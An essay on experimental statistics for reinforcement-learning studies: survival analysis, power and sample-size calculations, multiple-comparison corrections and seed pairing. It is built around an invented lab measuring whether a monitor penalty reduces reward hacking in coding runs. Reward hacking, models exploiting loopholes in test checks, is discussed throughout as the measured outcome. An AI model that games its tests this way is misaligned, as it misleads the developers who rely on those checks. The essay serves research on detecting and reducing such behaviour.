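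Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a trial ends, avoids both errors. Its standard comparison, the log-rank test, goes through the onsets in order. With ten runs in each arm and no difference between the arms, the first run to hack has a 10/20 chance of being a control run. If it is, nine of the 19 remaining clean runs are controls, so the chance for the next onset is 9/19. The test adds up these chances to get the expected number of onsets in the control arm and compares it with the actual number. A run that never hacks counts among the clean runs at every step until training ends, so the test uses the fact that it stayed clean that long without assuming whether or when it would have hacked later.

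### Ten seeds on hard and easy problems

In one case from Wong and colleagues' experiments, two outcomes seem to lead to different conclusions. With ten seeds per condition and no monitor, hacking occurred in all ten runs trained on hard problems and in six of the ten trained on easy ones.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the clean runs at least this unevenly. Four of the twenty runs stayed clean, and there are 4,845 ways to choose four runs from twenty. In 210 of them, all four come from the easy condition, a probability of 0.043. The opposite split, with all four in the hard condition, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087. The difference of forty percentage points is large, but with ten runs per condition it is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

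Yet the paper reports that hacking began an average of 70 steps later on easy problems (p < 0.001). The results do not conflict, because timing can reveal a difference that a count misses. But Wong and colleagues do not name the test or say which runs they pooled, and the plot also includes runs with two types of monitor. If the test used every run in the plot, it may have compared about thirty runs per condition, and the 70 steps would be an average over monitored and unmonitored training.

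They also do not say how they treated runs that never hacked. The reported delay of 70 steps suggests that they left these runs out of the average, at least if it covers only unmonitored runs. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking without an intervention began after about 80 to 100 steps. If onset on hard problems was similar here, entering 400 for the four in ten easy runs that never hacked would by itself have raised the easy average by about 120 steps. Without those four, the comparison is between ten hard runs and six easy ones, and a test based on the order of onsets would give p below 0.001 only if at most two of the 60 possible pairs of a hard and an easy run were out of order. That is possible, but pooling monitored and unmonitored runs seems the likelier explanation for so small a p-value.

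The four clean runs were probably not just slower to start hacking. Wong and colleagues continued training on the easy problems to 800 steps, and the final hacking rates hardly changed. Easier problems may therefore prevent hacking in some runs and delay it in others. The evidence for a delay is stronger, but it is hard to say how strong without knowing the step at which hacking began in each run. A survival curve for each condition would show both effects in little space by plotting the share of runs still clean at each step.

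### Estimating hacking while it is still rare

If researchers could measure an outcome early in training, they would save most of the compute a run uses. They could count early hacks, but at the untrained model's rate, the first 20 steps in the coding environment contain only about five attempts. Two runs with the same underlying rate could easily produce three and seven attempts by chance.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how rarely the model would write that text on its own. If the model would write an opening a thousandth as often as the researchers supplied it, an exploit that follows counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

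Early in training, the method's estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned an exploit, so the supplied openings did not cover the usual way exploits arose.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% from the ten in which they did not. However, this mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, which is much easier than predicting which of several similar runs will hack. The models also learned by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. An early estimate could help a lab decide which runs to watch, but it should not replace the final hacking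 rate until someone has shown, across many reinforcement-learning runs, that interventions that change one also change the other.

### Measuring task performance and choosing the outcome in advance

A model that can no longer write working code may also stop hacking, so the hacking rate alone can make an intervention that damages the model look successful. To catch this, Wong and colleagues also test each trained model on programming problems with the loophole closed. Counting a collapsed run as a failure rather than a clean run helps prevent the same mistake. In a survival comparison, the failure should be recorded at the step where the run collapsed.

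*Steering RL Training* looked for interventions whose performance was not significantly below that of models trained without the loophole. This requirement is weak when there are few runs, because a noisy experiment can miss a large loss. A non-inferiority test instead requires researchers to show that the loss is acceptably small. They state the largest loss they would accept, and the intervention passes only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Suppose the invented lab would accept a loss of three percentage points in coding performance, and that performance has a standard deviation of three points between runs. With ten runs per arm, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is about 2.3 points above the observed loss, so an intervention would pass with an observed loss of zero but fail with an observed loss of one point.

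Testing several outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If an intervention does nothing and researchers test four independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 19%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers this figure, but choosing among several definitions of onset or several thresholds raises it. Researchers should therefore name one primary outcome, with its exact definition and test, before training starts, and report the others as secondary. Requiring both less hacking and acceptable performance does not add to the risk of a false positive, because the intervention has to pass both tests.

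Reveron-Fonseca wrote down the main comparisons and the smallest differences that would count before starting the relevant runs. One prediction was that agents with memory would beat equally large agents without it by at least 15 points, even if the agents without memory could see a clock. The difference was 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041, so the prediction failed. Without the threshold, this result could have been taken as confirming a benefit of memory. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* similarly reports a 9.1-point improvement in following requests to reason in English as real but short of the target set before training.

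The invented lab's primary outcome will be the final hacking rate. The lab will measure it in each run with one response to each of about 700 unseen prompts, then average it over every run in the arm, counting all responses from collapsed runs as hacking. Coding performance must also pass the three-point test. The lab will report the share of runs that hacked and a survival curve of onset steps, but won't use either to decide whether to adopt the penalty.

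## Power analysis: how many runs an experiment needs

The invented lab wants to detect a 15-point drop in the final hacking rate, which varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Power analysis uses these two numbers and the error rates the lab will accept to calculate how many runs the experiment needs.

Suppose each arm has n independent runs with between-run standard deviation σ, and the intervention truly lowers the mean by Δ. The observed difference between the arms varies around Δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual threshold it counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, 80% of the differences that the lab might observe must lie beyond that point. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.80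 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

The formula uses 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. These become 2.58 for a 1% rate and 1.28 for 90% power. If the arms vary by different amounts, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ², as in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. The formula assumes independent arms, and running both on the same seeds may reduce the number of runs needed.

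For the lab, (20/15)² is 1.78, so n is 27.9. This is slightly too low, because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the same runs, which raises the threshold for significance. With ten runs per arm, the threshold is 2.10 standard errors instead of the normal threshold of 1.96. A simple correction adds a quarter of the squared normal threshold to n, which at the 5% level is 1.96²/4, or about one run per arm. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same rule of thumb, from the statisticians Snedecor and Cochran, for trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment and often have few groups. Software can also compute the exact answer from the noncentral t-distribution, which describes the t-statistic when a real difference exists. Both methods give 29 runs per arm, or 58 in all.

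The lab planned 20 runs. The table shows what it could expect from 20 runs, and from other numbers of runs, if the penalty really lowers hacking by 15 points. The last column gives the average drop the lab would observe in experiments with significant results.

| Runs per arm | Power | Average observed drop when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | about 30 points |
| 10 | 35% | 24 points |
| 20 | 64% | 19 points |
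| 29 | 80% | 17 points |

With ten runs per arm, the experiment would miss a worthwhile penalty about two times in three. The smallest drop it could detect with 80% power is about 26 percentage points, from a hacking rate of 40% to 14%. A one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction, would need 23 runs per arm instead of 29. But the lab could then never call an increase in hacking significant, however large, and it would presumably want to know if the penalty had made hacking worse.

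In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, 58 runs would take about 460 to 700 GPU-hours, which many labs could afford. If each run took as many GPU-hours as Zheng and colleagues' runs on a 32-billion-weight model, 58 runs would take about 650,000 GPU-hours.

The invented numbers are not unusually pessimistic. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, applies the same formula to runs whose scores vary by about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. The number is inversely proportional to Δ², so halving the effect quadruples the runs needed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* estimates that telling apart two skills whose success rates differ by 18 points would take about 46 seeds per condition, because each rate varies by about 30 points between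 runs.

σ enters as a square too. Verma reports that a version of the training with weights stored in 4-bit precision varied about a third as much between seeds, which cut one comparison from 56 seeds to about 7. A lab can use such a recipe only if it also wants to know about that recipe, since an intervention may work differently when the rest of the training changes.

### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

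In the lab's experiment with ten runs per arm, the standard error is 8.9 points, so an observed drop has to reach about 19 points to be significant. Because the true drop is 15 points, the lab can get a significant result only when chance makes the drop look larger, and the drops in its significant results would average 24 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named this inflation the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also calculated how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated many two-group trials. Significant estimates were on average 1.13 times the true effect at 80%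 power, 1.55 times at 40% and 1.78 times at 30%. At 30% power, only 4% of the significant estimates with the right sign were within 25% of the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child 56% of the time, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by two percentage points or less. If the true difference were one point, even a survey this large would be far too small to detect it reliably. A statistically significant result would overstate the difference eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

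They also object to planning around the smallest effect that matters, because the true effect may be smaller still. This seems a minor problem when the experiment is meant to inform a decision, since the lab loses little by missing an effect too small to act on. The greater danger is that the lab overestimates a small effect and acts on it. Suppose the penalty really lowers hacking by 8 points, which is not enough to justify its drawbacks. With ten runs per arm, the lab would still get a significant result about 13% of the time, and the drop it observed in those cases would average about 22 points. It would then adopt the penalty because of an estimate nearly three times the true effect. A lab can guard against this by reporting the whole confidence interval, which in such cases would usually extend almost to zero.

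Comparisons between single runs are even less reliable. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* estimates that if a method truly raised success by 7.7 points, a gain another group had published for a similar kind of agent, a comparison with one run per arm would get the sign wrong 33 to 44% of the time. This estimate assumes run-to-run variation like that in the paper's own experiments, and the range depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

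### Choosing a test for few and irregular runs

The formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, but hacking rates may fall into two groups or have a long tail. In a 2018 tutorial on power analysis for deep reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues checked how often standard tests give false positives. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and tested for a difference. Since every run came from the same algorithm, each significant result was a false positive. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different standard deviations, gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time. Any lab with a few dozen control runs can do the same check on its own outcome.

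The follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), compares six tests: the t-test, Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney test, a ranked t-test, the bootstrap and the permutation test. The Mann-Whitney test and the ranked t-test replace outcomes with their ranks. The permutation test shuffles the arm labels to see how often chance produces as large a difference. The paper applies the tests to samples from bell-shaped, two-peaked and skewed distributions, and from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms.

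The bootstrap produced far too many false positives unless each arm had more than 40 seeds, as did the permutation test with fewer than five seeds per arm. The rank tests, which textbooks often recommend for irregular data, gave false positives more than 10% of the time at every sample size when both distributions had two peaks and one was twice as spread out as the other. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, their false-positive rate rose as seeds were added. The two t-tests performed best. Their false-positive rate reached about 10% when at least one arm was skewed, and slightly exceeded 5% when an arm had two peaks and fewer than ten seeds.

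Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's t-test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01. For the invented lab, a threshold of 0.01 would raise the requirement from 29 runs per arm to 44. The extra runs seem hard to justify here, because the worst error rates arose when the two arms had equal averages but differently shaped distributions, and a penalty with no effect would not change the distribution's shape. The stricter threshold makes more sense if the lab fears that the penalty will make most runs cleaner and a few much worse, without changing the average.

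The 2019 paper also reports that, for two bell-shaped distributions one standard deviation apart, the t-test detected the difference 28% of the time with five seeds per arm, 56% with ten and 87% with twenty. The paper recommends about 100 seeds for an effect of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation and 5 to 10 for two. The corrected formula gives 64, 17 and 5. The paper's figures for the two smaller effects are higher mainly because its simulations tested only certain sample sizes, with none between 50 and 100 seeds. With three runs per arm, a Mann-Whitney test cannot reach significance. There are only 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three, so even complete separation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

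### How little a pilot reveals about the standard deviation

Unlike the lab in the example, a real lab has to estimate its standard deviation, usually from a small pilot. In the 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues ran two versions of an algorithm on five seeds each and found a difference of 1,382 points of reward (p = 0.1). From the pilot's standard deviations, they calculated that five seeds would detect a difference of this size 49% of the time and ten seeds 81% of the time. They then ran ten seeds and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037). Their calculation used a one-sided threshold, and for a two-sided test the power with ten seeds would be nearer 70%. They also used the difference observed in the pilot as Δ, which Gelman and Carlin advise against because researchers tend to follow up pilots in which chance has enlarged the effect. A pilot is useful for estimating σ, but Δ should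 be chosen based on the decision the experiment will inform.

Even σ is hard to estimate from a few runs. Suppose a pilot gives a standard deviation of 20 points. The next table shows which true values of σ are compatible with that estimate if the outcomes are normally distributed. The intervals for three and five runs would extend beyond 50 points, but the standard deviation of a percentage cannot exceed 50 points. The third column gives an upper bound that should exceed the true σ in 80% of pilots, and the last column gives the number of runs needed to detect a 15-point drop if σ equaled that bound.

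| Pilot runs | 95% interval for σ | 80% upper bound for σ | Runs per arm at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 to 50 points | 42 points | 126 |
| 5 | 12 to 50 points | 31 points | 69 |
| 10 | 14 to 37 points | 26 points | 48 |
| 20 | 15 to 29 points | 24 points | 40 |

Planning with the upper bound protects the lab if the pilot runs happened to vary too little. If the pilot was accurate, the upper bound requires more runs than necessary. A larger pilot reduces this excess, and the table shows that using twenty pilot runs instead of five saves 29 runs in each arm of the main experiment. The lab can often count the pilot runs towards its control arm if it does not change the recipe afterwards.

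Colas and colleagues show that, without such protection, it is not unusual for five pilot runs to give a standard deviation 40% too low, which would lead researchers to plan 7 runs per arm for an experiment that needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates from three seeds that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm. But those three seeds are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the same calculation could give anywhere from 4 to about 400 seeds per arm.

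*CRAX* measured the effect of adding seeds on safe-reinforcement-learning tasks. Its simulations run fast enough to train eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for each final score averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Much of the early improvement comes from estimating the standard deviation more precisely. The half-width is the standard error times a multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 12.7 with two seeds, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five, and falls toward 1.96 as more seeds are added.

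*CRAX* describes the gains beyond five seeds as small on most tasks and uses ten for its main results. That may be reasonable for a broad picture of how methods perform, but it is poor guidance for testing one intervention. Going from five seeds to twenty still halves the standard error, and in the invented example it raises power from 18% to 64%. Precision also varied between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks to measure and about 30% on the three hardest, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful. Reducing the half-width from 30% to 5% would take about 36 times as many runs, so a standard deviation from one task is not a reliable estimate for another.

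On two of the tasks, the interval with three seeds was narrower than with twenty because the first three runs happened to agree. No one could have known this from the three-seed results alone. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from three runs is less than a third of the true value about one time in ten. With an estimate that low, the invented lab would conclude that it needed five runs per arm or fewer. Such underestimates are more likely when outcomes fall into two groups. On the hardest skill in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a run had about a 30% chance of failing. Five pilot runs would therefore all succeed about 17% of the time, and their standard deviation would leave out the main source of variation.

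For irregular outcomes, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They choose a plausible distribution for each arm, draw a set of runs from each, apply the planned test, repeat this several thousand times and count the significant results. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) did this after a comparison with five seeds found no significant difference between its method and four others. It based the simulation on the variation in those five seeds and assumed that the other methods' worst cases were 1.5 times as bad as its own. A Mann-Whitney test would have detected that difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen, so the initial null result was weak evidence that the methods performed equally. With fifteen seeds, the actual test found a significant difference from every competitor. A simulation based on five runs is as uncertain as a five-run pilot,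 so the lab should repeat it with a wider spread and a few failed runs added before relying on it. Adding seeds because the first result was not significant also raises the false-positive rate unless the test allows for it.

### Claims that a failure never occurs

A different calculation applies when the claim is that an intervention prevents some failure altogether. Suppose a run fails with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate:

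p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After three clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%, so the recipe could still fail more often than it works. Ten clean runs lower the bound to 26%, but if one of the ten fails, it is 39%. For more than about twenty clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. A lab needs 29 clean runs to bring the bound below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

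For 50 clean runs, the formula gives a bound of 5.8%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives 7.1% because it uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that also splits its error between the two ends. With so few runs, reporting a bound matters more than which method is used to calculate it, since "0 of 3" looks like much stronger evidence than it is.

The n in the formula is the number of runs, not the number of responses from one model. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* reported that a trained agent had clicked the right button in 0 of 14 tests, and concluded that this kind of training could not teach the click. The researchers withdrew that conclusion after they repeated the training with five seeds and the agents clicked correctly 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time.

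Showing that an intervention reduces the rate of an uncommon failure takes more runs than putting a bound on that rate. To detect a fall from 20% of runs to 5% with 80% power, a lab needs about 75 runs per arm. This is one more reason to prefer a graded outcome, such as the hacking rate, when it captures the harm.

### Showing that performance has not fallen

The lab's second requirement is the non-inferiority test on coding performance, which must rule out a three-point loss even though performance varies by three points between runs. According to the table in the 2019 paper, an ordinary significance test with ten runs per arm would miss a real loss of that size 44% of the time.

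If M is the margin, here three points, and L is the true loss, the distance to detect is M − L. The test is one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ²/(M − L)².

With the small-sample correction of 0.7 runs for this threshold, the lab needs 14 runs per arm if the penalty does not reduce performance. If the penalty reduces performance by one point, which the lab would accept, it needs 29 runs per arm, because only two points remain between the true loss and the margin. Assuming zero loss when planning is therefore optimistic for any intervention that might slightly reduce performance.

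A lab that wants to show that performance has neither fallen nor risen by M or more can use an equivalence test, which combines a test against a loss of M with a test against a gain of M. Both must succeed. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* shows how to calculate the exact power of this procedure. With the same numbers and no true difference, the equivalence test needs about 18 runs per arm. The invented lab has no reason to rule out a gain, so it needs only the test against a loss.

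The penalty has to pass tests on both hacking and performance, and its chance of passing both is lower than the power of either test. With ten runs per arm, a penalty that lowers hacking by 15 points and doesn't reduce performance would pass the hacking test 35% of the time and the performance test 69% of the time. If the two outcomes vary independently, it would pass both about one time in four. With 29 runs per arm, it would almost always pass the performance test, and its chance of passing both would be about 79%. If the penalty lowers performance by one point, that chance falls to about 65%. In that case, the lab should plan each test for 90% power, which takes 40 runs per arm.

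### Testing several interventions at once

Safety studies often compare several interventions with one control arm, which raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With three penalties, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The lab would then need 39 runs per arm instead of 29, or 156 in total across the four arms. If it split its original budget of 20 runs into four arms of five, it would detect a 15-point effect of any given penalty less than 10% of the time. A lab with that budget would learn more by testing only one penalty, chosen in advance.

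Holm's method controls the same risk as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3. If it passes, the method compares the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, treats training seeds as its independent units and applies Holm's method within seven families of 10 to 150 related tests each. In the largest family, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0003, which a handful of seeds may be too few to reach even if the effect has the same sign in every seed.

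Which comparisons count as a family is partly a matter of judgement. If the lab will adopt whichever of three penalties looks best, the three comparisons form one family because they inform one decision. If three teams test unrelated interventions in the same month, there is little reason to correct one team's result for the others. The lab can also save some runs by making the shared control arm larger, since every comparison uses it. For k interventions, the most efficient control arm has √k times as many runs as each intervention arm, or about 1.7 times for three penalties.

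## Common random numbers: running both arms on the same seeds

The invented lab needs 58 runs partly because its two arms use different seeds. It could cancel some of the random variation by training one control run and one intervention run on each seed and comparing the two. If seed 3 puts several hard problems early in training, where a first hack earns the most reinforcement, it may raise hacking in both runs and leave the difference between them about the same. Researchers who compare simulated systems have done this since the 1950s and call the technique common random numbers.

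### How correlation changes the variance

For a given seed, let a be the amount by which the intervention run's outcome exceeds its arm's mean, and b the same for the control run. The difference between the runs then misses the true effect by a − b, and the square of this error is a² + b² − 2ab. Averaged over all seeds, a² is the variance σ₁² of the intervention arm and b² is the variance σ₀² of the control arm. The average of ab is the covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₀. Here ρ is the seed correlation, the correlation across seeds between the outcomes of two arms run on the same seed. Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n:

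variance of the paired difference = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n.

If ρ is zero, this is the variance for independent arms. A positive ρ reduces the variance, and a negative ρ increases it. When both arms have the same variance, a positive ρ reduces the result by the fraction ρ. *FlowCred* (2026) uses the same formula in a training method for video generators that compares alternative prompts on matched seeds.

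To plan a paired experiment, the lab needs the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, σ_D. The number of pairs for 80% power is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_D/Δ)² + 1.96²/2,

where the last term is the small-sample correction. With a standard deviation of 20 points in each arm and a ρ of 0.5, σ_D is also 20 points, and the formula gives 16 pairs. That is 32 runs instead of 58, or about 260 to 380 GPU-hours in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. The table shows other values of ρ, again for a true drop of 15 points.

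| Seed correlation ρ | Standard error with ten pairs | Power with ten pairs | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 10.0 points | 27% | 37 |
| 0 | 8.9 points | 32% | 30 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 points | 41% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 points | 56% | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 points | 85% | 10 |

The gain is smaller if the intervention makes its own arm much more consistent. Suppose the penalty works so well that σ₁ falls to 5 points while σ₀ stays at 20. A ρ of 0.5 then reduces the variance by 24% instead of 50%, because the intervention runs vary so little that the covariance between the arms is small relative to their total variance.

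### The price of pairing

When ρ is zero, ten pairs give 32% power, slightly less than the 35% from ten independent runs per arm. The standard error is the same, but the paired test estimates it with fewer degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the standard deviation. Ten differences leave nine, while two separate groups of ten leave eighteen, so pairing raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.10 to 2.26. If each analysis estimates its standard deviation accurately, the paired interval is narrower only when ρ is above about 0.14, the point at which √(1 − ρ) falls below 2.10/2.26.

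This threshold is about 0.06 with twenty pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.58 with three. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) compared two ways of assigning tool failures while training a language model with two billion weights to use simulated office tools. On three shared seeds, final success differed by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points, always in favour of the same method. The mean difference is 5.1 points, but with only two degrees of freedom, the t-based 95% interval runs from −6.6 to 16.7.

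*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) advises, "In doubt, it is better to pair." This is good advice with ten or more pairs, where pairing does little harm if the correlation is weak and saves many runs if it is strong. With three pairs, the advice relies on a correlation that few labs will have measured. The paper's explanation also overstates the gain from pairing, because it gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B instead of √(σ_A² + σ_B²). For two arms with standard deviations of 20 points each, that gives 40 points instead of about 28.

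### Why the same seed can produce different luck

A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a seed and returns them in order, regardless of what they are used for. Suppose a training program uses one global generator for everything, and its sampler takes one number for each token. In the control arm, a response uses numbers 5,001 to 5,300, so the next response starts with number 5,301. In the intervention arm, a monitor flags the same response, so the program drops it and samples a 200-token replacement. The next response now starts with number 5,501. Every later token and the next shuffle of the problems then get different numbers than in the control arm, even though both runs have the same seed.

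Once a penalty has changed the weights slightly, a response that is one token longer has the same effect as dropping a response.

A change to the network can misalign the two arms' random draws before training begins. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on whether an agent learns better internal representations when its network has an additional part that predicts the next state. The task is Puddle World, in which an agent crosses a small map from a random starting point. The larger network needs more random starting weights, so it takes more numbers from the global generator. The two agents then start in different places and collect very different data. An average over many seeds would still be correct, but sharing the seed would have no benefit.

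*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows the same fault in simulated epidemics. A vaccine with zero efficacy should not change the epidemic. But if the program draws a random number to check whether each vaccinated person is protected, every later event gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine, and the epidemic takes another course.

### Synchronising the draws

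Synchronisation means using each random draw for the same purpose in both arms. The simplest method is to give each source of randomness its own generator, often called a stream. A lab could use separate streams for starting weights, data order, response sampling and the environment. In the Puddle World experiment, a larger network would then use more numbers from the starting-weights stream without affecting the starting points. Those points would match throughout, but the agents' observations would match only until they chose different actions, although Patterson and colleagues write that the two agents would receive exactly the same observations.

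Simulation studies routinely use this method. *From Annual Throughput to Vessel Schedules* (2026) compares models of ship arrivals at a port. It draws arrival times and cargo volumes from separate random streams, so a model that needs more draws for arrivals cannot change the cargo volumes. *Contextual Chain* (2026) tests schedules for exchanging updates between computers in a network. Its first version drew all random events from one stream, so schedules with different numbers of exchanges could have different message delays and losses on the same seed. The main timing experiment uses separate streams.

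Separate streams solve only part of the problem for a language model. If one response grows by a token, the data order stays the same, but all later responses still receive shifted numbers. Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event it serves:

random number = g(seed, label).

The function g is a counter-based generator, which scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random, without using any earlier draws. A label might be "step 25, problem 112, response 3, token 40". That token gets the same number in both arms, even if the arms have generated different numbers of tokens before it.

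A simpler version works with the many sampling programs that accept a seed for each response but not for each token. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026), a study of image generators, gives prompt number i in run s the seed 1,000,003 × s + i. With 5,000 prompts, no two runs can use the same seed, and the result for one prompt doesn't depend on how the software groups the others or whether a job restarts. A reinforcement-learning program would also need the training step and the response number in the formula. Without the step, it would reuse the same draws every time a problem came back.

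To choose labels, the lab must decide which events count as the same in both arms. In Sakib's experiments, the label for a tool failure contains the tool, the record it acts on and how many times the agent has tried that combination. It leaves out the wording of the request, so an agent cannot escape a simulated outage by rephrasing. If an intervention removes some problems from training, the lab should label draws by the problem's identity rather than its position in the batch, because positions shift when a problem is removed.

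### How much synchronisation can save

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured the benefit in simulated populations by comparing synchronised random-number streams with the usual single generator. They gave each kind of decision its own stream, moved every stream to a new fixed position at each time step, and assigned each simulated person a place in the list of numbers drawn. Both versions used the same seeds in every scenario, so the benefit comes from synchronisation alone.

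In a simulation of childbirth, the synchronised version needed 38 times fewer runs to estimate how many deaths a treatment for severe bleeding prevented when the treatment reached 10% of women, but only three times fewer when it reached 90%. In a simulated epidemic, the reduction in runs was more than tenfold when 5% of people received a vaccine and about 20% when 90% did. The reduction also shrank over time. For estimates of the HIV infections prevented by a circumcision programme, it fell from 24-fold after five years to 2.3-fold after twenty and 1.4-fold after fifty.

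Pairing thus helped most when the intervention affected few people and its effects had little time to spread. A training run is more like the cases where pairing helped less, because each update changes the model that produces all later responses. If the computation is deterministic, two paired runs that differ only in a penalty on flagged responses stay identical until the monitor flags a response. At the untrained model's hacking rate in the coding environment, that would happen after about four of the 400 steps. From then on the weights differ, and the same random number can select different tokens in the two arms. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much correlation remains at the end of training.

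### When shared draws increase the variance

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, gave conditions that guarantee the technique helps. The first is monotonicity, which means that a larger random number never pushes the outcomes of the two systems in opposite directions. Suppose two designs for a shop differ in how fast the single cashier works. The simulation can convert each random number into a service time by rank, so that 0.9 gives a time longer than 90% of all service times. A larger number then means a longer service, which can only delay later departures in both designs. Outcomes that rise together with every independent random number cannot be negatively correlated, so ρ is at least zero.

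The second condition is continuity, meaning that small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the outcome. If it holds, the variance of the difference shrinks towards zero as the two systems become more alike. Once they are similar enough, using each random draw for the same purpose in both systems also gives a lower variance than any other assignment that changes the outcome. This supports the usual advice to keep a separate random-number stream for each kind of event.

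The guarantee can fail when events change order. Glasserman and Yao describe two kinds of customers who share one queue. If customers of the first kind arrive faster, those of the second kind wait longer. The first kind's departures in one design can then be negatively correlated with the second kind's departures in another, so using shared random numbers to compare them may increase the variance of the estimated difference.

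*On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with a typical inventory model in which shared draws induced negative correlation and increased the variance. This could happen if a burst of orders reached a warehouse just after a delivery under one restocking policy and just before the delivery under another. The same burst would then be harmless in one simulation and costly in the other. In the same experiments, using a separate random-number stream for each input usually, but not always, reduced the variance most.

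Neither of Glasserman and Yao's conditions holds when a language model samples text. A simple sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as wide as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. The order of the tokens is arbitrary, so a larger random number doesn't mean more hacking. The process is also discontinuous, because a tiny change in the probabilities can move a boundary past the random number and select a different token, which may decide whether the code passes its tests.

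So pairing is not guaranteed to help in reinforcement learning, although it may well do so. A seed that puts hard problems early seems likely to encourage hacking in both arms. But a seed could conceivably affect the arms in opposite ways. Many early hacks could lead the control model to hack more, while giving the intervention model more penalties to learn from, so that it learns sooner to avoid hacking. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that pairing reduced variance in an economic simulation with learning agents, but it tested only one simulator and one type of intervention.

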